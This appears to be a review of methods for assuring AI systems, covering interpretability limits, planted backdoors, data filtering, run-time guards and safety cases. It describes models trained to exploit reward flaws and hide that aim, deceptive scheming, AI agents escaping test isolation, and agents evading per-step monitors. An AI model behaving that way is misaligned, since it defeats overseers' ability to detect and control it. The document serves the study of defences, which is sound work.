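Most analyses cover only part of a model. If one covered 30% of the computation and found no deception, there could still be deception in the other 70%, and nobody can yet measure such percentages properly. Barez and colleagues want analysts to say exactly what they searched, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of components that scored highest for influence on the output.

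Explanations of very small networks have turned out to be incomplete too. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks combine permutations. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. Wu's group then showed that both were incomplete. Explanations of large language models could be incomplete in many more ways, because those networks are far larger.

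Tools for reading a network can also fail without any visible sign. A probe fitted on English invoices might miss the same fault in Polish ones without raising an error. Steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way, often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the examples used to create them.

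Barez and colleagues also report a 2026 result that AI agents investigating other models did not clearly do better when given current tools for reading a model's internals than when allowed to experiment with inputs and outputs. The review calls the belief that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

### A blind audit of a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, directly tested whether investigators could find a hidden aim in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training.

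The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about these flaws. One document might say that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting many of the flaws and for not admitting its aim when asked. The finished model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

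Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all identified the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to elicit signs of the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed to identify the objective.

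The result is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from inspecting the network. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the invented documents described the flaws openly. An investigator who found one of these documents had most of the answer. If the invoice assistant had come to favour a supplier by accident, there would probably be no document describing the flaw.

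Because the researchers planted the aim, they could check whether a team had found it, which isn't possible with an ordinary model. But one model and four teams are too few to establish how often such audits succeed. The teams also had reason to expect that something was wrong, and the game included no harmless model, so the researchers couldn't measure how often teams would report an aim that didn't exist.

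### Nanda's doubts about finding deception

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argues for inspecting the internals of AI models. He says people can currently find a way to trick a model only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and list the dangerous knowledge it contains. He also thinks opacity keeps AI out of some financial work, because nobody can fully set the limits of a model's behaviour.

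In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disputes a common argument that he used to believe. The argument is that a clever deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal workings. Nanda now thinks people who make this argument judge outward tests strictly but overlook equally serious problems with reading internals.

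Nanda's hardest problem is showing that a model is not deceptive. Finding evidence of deception inside it would be informative, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is absent, because investigators may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule out deception. Networks seem to contain some tidy structure along with many half-learned patterns and special cases. He guesses that an important ability such as deception would be in the tidy part, but he can't be sure.

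To get around this, a reader of the post suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. The interpretation would then be something like an analysable design, because the part nobody understood could no longer affect the output. Another reader objected that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model that it tries to explain. Someone else doubted that this kind of understanding would be enough, because a feature's exact numerical value can carry information that its label leaves out. The suggestion is good in principle, but nobody is close to carrying it out on a useful model.

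Nanda doesn't expect outward tests to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems either, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and he still wants people to work on interpretability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective. A probe costs so little to run that a company could apply it to every payment and run a more expensive check on any it flags.

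An imperfect probe is useful if it catches cases that other checks miss. Suppose it misses 20% of bad payments, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of bad payments get past both. If the probe also misses every bad payment that the monitor misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the monitor alone.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he argued for methods that researchers can test on current models against a concrete safety goal. He cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

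### Planted faults that no feasible test can find

Better tools might remove the trouble Nanda describes in some networks, but Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that they can't in all. They imagine a company that pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. The contractor plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

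If the company can only run the classifier, the contractor can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The company could compare the altered version with an honest one and still not find an input on which they differ in any feasible amount of time. The theorem relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, similar to those behind digital signatures.

They also proved a stronger result for certain simple kinds of network. Even if the company has every weight and all the training data, no feasible test can distinguish a tampered network of these kinds from an untampered one noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

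Unlike Rice's theorem, these results imply that checking a single finite network for a backdoor can be infeasible, even though trying every input would in principle expose it.

The stronger theorem doesn't cover transformers, and both theorems assume a skilled contractor who deliberately hides something. They give no reason to think that ordinary training would conceal an aim so well. But they do refute the claim that full access to a network is always enough to find what is wrong with it. A company that trains its own network on data it trusts avoids this contractor. The guard on the invoice assistant's payments is also unaffected.

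### Rudin's case for readable models

A developer can sometimes choose a model that people can read instead of inspecting an opaque network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defended this approach in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. Nobody would need the opaque model if the two always agreed. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user may not know which ones.

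Rudin argued that people do not usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person, and its formula is a trade secret. A computer search found a list of rules about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can read these rules and object to them, for instance because they treat young men differently from young women.

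Rudin also gave a reason to expect such rules to exist. When data is noisy, many different models often predict about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. She described readable networks for images too, but nobody has found a short list of rules that reads an email as well as a language model does.

The invoice company can use her advice for part of the work. A language model could read each bill and fill in a form with the supplier, amount, date and order number. A short list of rules could then decide whether to approve the bill, such as by comparing the amount with the purchase order and checking for duplicates. The network could still misread a bill, but an accountant could see why the rules approved the payment. Rules would be harder to write for bills without a purchase order, such as one for a plumber's emergency visit.

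### Language models with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the language model itself more readable. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in a layer connects to many others, and the network can spread one concept over many units. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and limited the number of connections by keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

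To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

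One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark:

1. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another to whether it is single or double.
2. In a later layer, an attention component uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies its type from the second.
3. The model writes a closing mark of that type.

The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model does the task on the examples they studied.

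Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets. With *k* opening brackets among *n* tokens, the average is roughly *k*/*n*, so it falls as the text gets longer. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly write two closing brackets. In 20 tokens, they would give 0.1, and it would wrongly write one.

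Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then produced it in the complete model by making the list longer. Longer lists also caused the failure in ordinary models of similar ability. They could cause the opposite error by adding extra brackets in a comment before the list. So they learned something from the circuit about inputs they had not tried, which they could not have learned from a test score alone.

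Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, in training and in use. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Keeping them readable is difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to read, but larger models take more computing power to run.

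To find readable circuits, the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day's work on each. In the quotation circuit, the main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, the main components had 283 such connections, and parts left out of the simplified description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

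A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models. In an ordinary network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The models tested were all tiny by current standards: a sparse model that writes code, a matched pair of models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary language model with 70 million weights.

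Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They suggest building a sparse partner for one narrow subject, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does. So far they have shown the method only on four-layer models and simple Python tasks.

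### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning certain things. This matters most for open models, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them. Protections added after the main training, such as teaching a model to refuse, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed text related to biological weapons from the data before training.

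Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and kept any document with fewer than two of them. A small trained classifier could then select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main training set.

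The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure, since someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore used 868 questions that other models could not answer by guessing from the options alone, and 1,076 in which the model never saw the options side by side.

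On questions that did not show answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than models with the best protections added after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in other subjects.

The most impressive result was that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the missing subject as models with protections added later. The researchers retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about that subject. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of the later protections, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

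This resistance has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so a determined group could do much more. Attacks that altered the models' internal activity also worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the others. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that these attacks taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than facts about biology.

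The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, made them much worse at this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

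O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could often search for the information directly. They also think this gap could be useful in models whose weights stay private, because a company could connect the model to a specialist library for trusted users only.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect by training models on deliberately false documents about the subject. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology taught the models how answers in the field tend to look.

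### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A filter has to catch nearly every relevant document, and people disagree about which documents are relevant. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tolerates more mistakes. A developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject and labels some of the documents about it. During training, the program uses the labelled documents to adjust mainly the reserved part, which the developer deletes afterwards. Unlabelled documents about the subject may do less harm than they would after filtering, because the reserved part already handles the subject and tends to absorb what the network learns from them.

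*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an improved version, SGTM, by removing knowledge of biology from models trained on Wikipedia. The models had about 250 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as O'Brien's. For the same loss of other knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than the earlier version did. It also did better than filtering when some labels were wrong. The earlier version wasted much computing power. After full training, it predicted both biology and other text only about as well as a model trained on lightly filtered data did after 20% of its training.

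With SGTM, recovering the lost biology through retraining also took about seven times as many steps as it did for a model whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. That is encouraging, but a method that works on a small model trained on an encyclopedia may not work on one trained on much of the internet. The deleted part of the model may also hold knowledge that people want to keep, since biology overlaps with medicine and chemistry.

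### Whether absent information stays absent

These experiments partly support Drexler's claim that information absent from all of a system's inputs will be absent from its outputs. Filtered web text can't fully meet that condition, because some relevant documents will get through and general biology remains. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a fairly simple filter can still remove enough to make a meaningful difference, at least for one subject and one size of model. A larger model might learn more from the documents the filter misses, or infer more from the general biology left in.

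Retraining a model or adding text to its prompt breaks Drexler's condition, so his claim doesn't cover what happens next. The experiments partly do. A filtered model learned slowly from retraining but could immediately use an abstract in its prompt. Missing knowledge is therefore a much weaker protection for an agent that reads email and searches the web than for a model that works alone.

Filtering also suits some safety claims better than others. It can remove facts from the training data, but a tendency to favour one supplier isn't a fact that can be deleted. Even knowledge of fraud would be hard to remove from an invoice assistant, because accountants learn to recognise false bills from the same textbooks that explain how people disguise them.

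## The record of engineered systems with untrusted parts

Researchers can't yet inspect the invoice assistant's network, or control what it learns, well enough for the company to rely on the network alone. Engineers have long had to build systems with parts they could not fully check. Cars contain purchased software of uncertain quality, and aircraft have pilots who can faint.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, so its designers didn't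 need to understand the pilot. This is an example of run-time assurance, in which software checks a system while it operates and overrides unsafe commands. Engineers have since tried it on aircraft controlled by neural networks.

### Two views of where to put trust

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two approaches to a system with an AI component. In the dependability approach, engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which they can verify by conventional methods. In the trustworthiness approach, they try to assure the AI component itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Many systems fall between the two, with engineers placing some trust in the AI component and also guarding it.

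Bloomfield and Rushby lean toward guards because critical systems have to be extremely reliable. In commercial aircraft, failures that prevent a safe landing must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to support that figure. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

Aircraft makers examine a system's design as well as testing it. Suppose a team has studied a system thoroughly enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without a failure then justify expecting about 10*n* more. Without that knowledge of the design, the system has only an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. With that confidence, the team could test for 10,000 hours, approve 100,000 hours of use in the first year, and use that year's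 record to help approve the next.

Certified aircraft software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then look for code that no test used, because it might do something unintended. Nobody can study a large neural network this way. Cofer notes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) that nothing in a network's code traces back to a requirement, and adds in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that tests can easily use all of that code and still miss unintended behaviour.

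The case for guards is weaker when the stakes are lower, because testing alone can in principle show that a system meets a modest target, such as misjudging no more than one invoice in a thousand.

### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It has these parts:

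- A complex controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. It could be a neural network.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from certain starting states.
- A monitor measures the system's current state and reads the command that the complex controller proposes.
- A switching rule determines whether that command goes through or the simple controller takes over.

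The rule depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within every limit from then on. If a car is heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour and is two feet away, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but not recoverable.

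Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*²/(2 × 5), so at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) it needs 400/10 = 40 metres. The simple controller just brakes as hard as it can.

The monitor runs every tenth of a second. Each time, it works out what would happen if the car followed the proposed command until the next check and then braked fully. At 20 metres per second, the results are:

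| Proposed command | Distance covered before the next check | Speed at the next check | Stopping distance from there | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 2.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 41.2 m | 43.2 m |
| Hold speed | 2.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 42.0 m |
| Brake fully | 2.0 m | 19.5 m/s | 38.0 m | 40.0 m |

If the wall is 43 metres away, the switching rule blocks acceleration but lets the car hold its speed. At the next check the wall is 41 metres away. Holding speed until the following check and then braking would take 42 metres, so the simple controller takes over and stops the car a metre from the wall.

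This works at every speed. If the car can stop now, the rule allows a command only if the car will still be able to stop at the next check. Otherwise the car brakes, which keeps it able to stop. The car therefore never hits the wall, whatever the complex controller proposes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also replace or retrain the complex controller without repeating the proof.

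Engineers can rarely write a short formula for the boundary of an aircraft's recoverable states. One alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state many times a second. The state counts as recoverable if the simulated aircraft breaks no limits and ends in a state it can safely maintain, such as level flight. Long simulations are less accurate, but short ones rule out slower recoveries. Allowing for these errors may make the guard so cautious that it interrupts safe flying. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable states.

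*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a variant in which nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance either, because software checks its plans during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Users still have to trust the checks and the model of flight that the checks use.

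### Trials with learned components

Boeing developed an experimental system in which a neural network tracks the centre line of a runway while an aircraft taxis. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network of this kind, with about 100 layers and more than two million weights. It used images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft was from the line and whether it was pointing the right way. A conventional controller then steered the aircraft. Fremont and four co-authors (2020) used a flight simulator to find conditions in which Boeing's system strayed far from the line.

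Cofer's team at the aerospace company Collins built safeguards around a neural network used to taxi an aircraft. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without using the network. One used GPS, another used conventional edge detection to find the line on the runway in camera images, and the third used acceleration measurements. Software selected the most reliable estimate at each moment, predicted where the aircraft would stop, and ordered it to slow down or halt if it might leave the runway. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to correct itself, which avoided some unnecessary halts.

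To test the guard, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only images from the morning, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The guard intervened and prevented a safety violation. DARPA (2020), the US military research agency, reported that Collins, Boeing and their partners had shown that such methods could improve aircraft safety during ground operations. Cofer's slides show individual runs and give no failure rate, so they are evidence that the guard can handle a known defect but don't establish how often it would fail.

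Collision avoidance in the air is harder because the other aircraft moves too. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes a network that learned to plan routes around other traffic. Its developers demonstrated it live at an airport in Washington state in 2021. They reported a relatively high number of failures and concluded that the network also needed a monitor.

In a later flight demonstration with two aircraft, Collins used such a monitor. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around the other aircraft. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and selected one of the two plans. The team again included a deliberately defective network. Before use, they also ran a verifier on the collision-avoidance network and found a case in which it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The monitor could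 also protect against faults that nobody had found.

Researchers have flown similar guards on small drones. Ancel and colleagues at NASA (2024) tested one that ran independently of the drone's autopilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes combining one with neural networks trained to inspect a spacecraft.

A human pilot flew the most demanding of these tests. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16. The guard gradually blended the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft approached a limit on altitude, acceleration or position. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits and never succeeded. Because the guard responds only to the aircraft's state and the commands, the result is also some evidence of how it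 would handle a network's bad commands. But 14 scenarios are few, and a network could produce combinations of commands that a pilot would not think to try.

### What regulators accept

Regulators have validated and accepted automatic collision warning systems for ordinary aircraft, including TCAS and its successor ACAS X, according to Katz and co-authors (2025). Neither depends on a neural network. The small ACAS Xu networks that researchers verified mainly save memory or computing time, according to Cofer, and conventional alternatives exist. In April 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still finalising certification standards for systems that detect and avoid other traffic, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026).

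The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 describes how to add monitors to uncrewed aircraft for functions that are too complex to certify. Cofer explained in 2020 that the standard's supporters wanted the FAA to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that developers could change the neural network without recertifying the whole aircraft. The FAA had not yet adopted this as policy.

In 2023 the European Union's aviation regulator published guidance on machine learning for comment, while an industry committee worked on a standard. Cofer proposed starting with networks whose failure would have only minor effects. He also thought engineers could use small networks with only a few well-defined numerical inputs for critical functions, because they might be able to prove that such networks contained no unintended behaviour. He did not expect networks that interpret images to meet the requirements for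 critical functions yet.

### Guards that depend on perception

A runway monitor can use GPS to find the runway's edge, but a self-driving car also has to avoid pedestrians, whose positions GPS does not provide. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a monitor needs both a description of how things move and a picture of what is around it now. Engineers can write down the rules for braking and friction, but they usually need machine learning to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. The monitor then depends on the same kind of component it is supposed to check.

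An Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. Bloomfield and Rushby give the investigators' timeline. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the laser sensor's classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading.

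A guard that relied on the same tracking software could have calculated the braking distance correctly and still failed to brake for the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining sensor data particularly poor. They say developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to show that these are accurate enough.

A guard can avoid machine learning if it does something simpler, such as braking for any solid object ahead. But an emergency brake addresses only some of the 37 categories used in one study of human drivers' accidents. In American tests, emergency braking systems sold in ordinary cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against side-on collisions at junctions. A simple guard can also brake unnecessarily, for example when the main system has correctly recognised an empty cardboard box and decided to drive over it.

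In a nuclear power station, a control system runs the plant, and a second system intervenes when conditions drift outside a safe range. If that fails, a shutdown system, which engineers have verified much more strictly, stops the reactor. The second system is there to make shutdowns rare, so it doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for cars, in which a second AI system would treat every unknown object cautiously and change lanes before the emergency brake has to act.

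Engineers can also change the job so that a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track needs much less perception than one on a public road. The invoice company could require suppliers to enter their bills in an online form, so that ordinary code could check them against purchase orders. A guard for emailed bills would probably need another language model to read them, and the same forgery might fool that model too.

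### Safe states and wrong assumptions

A guard also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can usually stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from other objects. These states are safe only in some circumstances. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. The invoice assistant can usually leave a bill unpaid safely for a day or two, as long as somebody deals with it.

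The switching rule must use something the guard can measure, such as distance, speed or an account number. Nobody has defined a measurable boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states for a hazard like "the assistant has begun to favour one supplier". Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with one specific job more easily than those of a general-purpose system.

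Like any proof that relies on a world model, the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the road in the braking example is icy and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it now needs 67 metres to stop. If the guard starts braking 40 metres from the wall, as it would on a dry road, the car hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 3 × 40), or about 12.6 metres per second (45 km/h). Engineers can assume the worst plausible grip, but then the car brakes earlier than necessary in good weather.

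Combining guards, such as a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor, helps only to the extent that they miss different cases. Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong reason to assume that failures are independent, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and no feasible amount of testing could confirm independence. Layers of different design usually improve reliability, though engineers can rarely calculate by how much.

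### From the design to the installed system

The Simplex proof assumes that the monitor and the simple controller actually run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that both must run in every control cycle, and that an operating system fault can crash either. A guard drawn as a separate box in a diagram may share a processor, a power supply or a password with the component it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider keeping such parts separate one of the hardest engineering problems in computer science, and advise engineers to use only well-tested methods for it.

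In 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which AI agents had reached real computer systems from test environments that were meant to be isolated. The developers blamed several of these failures on misconfiguration. Isolation of this kind is one of the simplest safeguards to specify, because it requires only that nothing inside can connect to anything outside. These cases are evidence that developers sometimes believe an environment is isolated when it isn't, but they don't refute the argument that a properly isolated agent can't reach outside systems.

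The invoice company similarly assumes that its assistant can reach the bank only through the guard. Software permissions for language-model agents depend on the same kind of separation. If a programmer left an old bank password in a settings file that the assistant can read, the assistant could pay any account directly, while the guard went on correctly checking the orders that reached it. The company could look for ways around the guard by trying to make a payment directly from inside the assistant's environment. It would have to repeat the test after every change to the installation, even changes unrelated to the network.

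## Safety cases and what outside reviewers found missing

The invoice company now has a guard it can read, a record of test results and a list of its assumptions. It still has to decide whether these show that the assistant is safe enough to use. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power justify decisions like this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have begun writing safety cases for their most capable models. In April 2026, outside reviewers published a detailed critique of a Google DeepMind safety case, and many of their objections concerned the system around the network.

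### A fragment of a safety case

Many safety cases link claims to evidence through explicit arguments. Their authors also state their assumptions, and reviewers look for defeaters, which are doubts that, if justified, would undermine a step in the argument.

Suppose the company's main claim is that wrong payments by the assistant will cost it less than €15,000 a month on average. It divides this claim according to how the money could be lost:

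| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money goes to an unlisted account | The guard rejects such orders, whatever the network's weights | The guard's code, and failed attempts to get around it | The assistant has no other route to the bank |
| Misjudged bills cost at most €8,800 a month on average | Errors are rare, and code limits each payment to €2,000 | 3,000 test invoices without a wrong payment | Future bills resemble the test bills |
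| The assistant does not deliberately favour a supplier | Such an aim would leave signs in the network or its written reasoning | Results from a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor | The probe or the monitor would detect the aim |

The €8,800 is based on the 3/*n* rule, which puts the error rate after 3,000 clean trials at no more than about 1 in 1,000. At 200 invoices a day for 22 working days, that means up to 4.4 wrong payments a month, each of at most €2,000.

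The first claim rests on the system architecture. The second combines a behavioural test with a limit in code. Only the third uses interpretability, through the probe. The network's architecture also matters to the third claim, because the monitor's record is more useful if the network can't reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

The third claim is the weakest, since nobody knows how often a probe or a monitor would miss an aim that a network learned by accident. The company could replace it with a claim about how much damage such an aim could do. If code requires a manager's approval for more than €5,000 a month to any one supplier, an assistant that secretly favours a supplier can overpay it by at most €5,000 before a manager has to look. The total is then €13,800, which is within the target if the assistant favours only one supplier and the manager pays attention.

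### DeepMind's argument about scheming

DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, took a similar approach. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini could not do severe harm even if its aims were bad, and did not try to prove that they were good.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two steps. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Gemini lacked at least one of these. With *H* for severe harm, *S* for stealth and *A* for awareness, the argument is:

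- If *H*, then *S* and *A*.
- Not *S*, or not *A*.
- Therefore not *H*.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must be in the premises. To support the second premise, DeepMind relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately to avoid influencing one another, then divided up the work of checking the logic, weighing the evidence and thinking of ways the system could cause harm. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of developers who write their own cases. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

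The outside reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with Rushby. Some of their complaints are that DeepMind did not follow the conventions of this kind of safety case, but those matter less than their objections to the substance.

### Ten missing components

Barrett and colleagues could not tell which system DeepMind was calling safe. DeepMind did not specify whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, its tools and the software controlling it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

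They then wrote the kind of system description they had expected to find. It listed eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts and runs the agent, its memory, its access rules, the gateway to its tools, and the monitors and logs. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model.

An agent may have abilities that its base model lacks. A model that knows little about its surroundings can learn about them from its prompts, stored notes or tool output. An agent can also carry out a series of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file and changing a setting, that together give it access it should not have. A monitor that checks each step separately may never raise an alarm. Gemini could therefore show little ability to act stealthily when tested on its own and still be part of a system that does.

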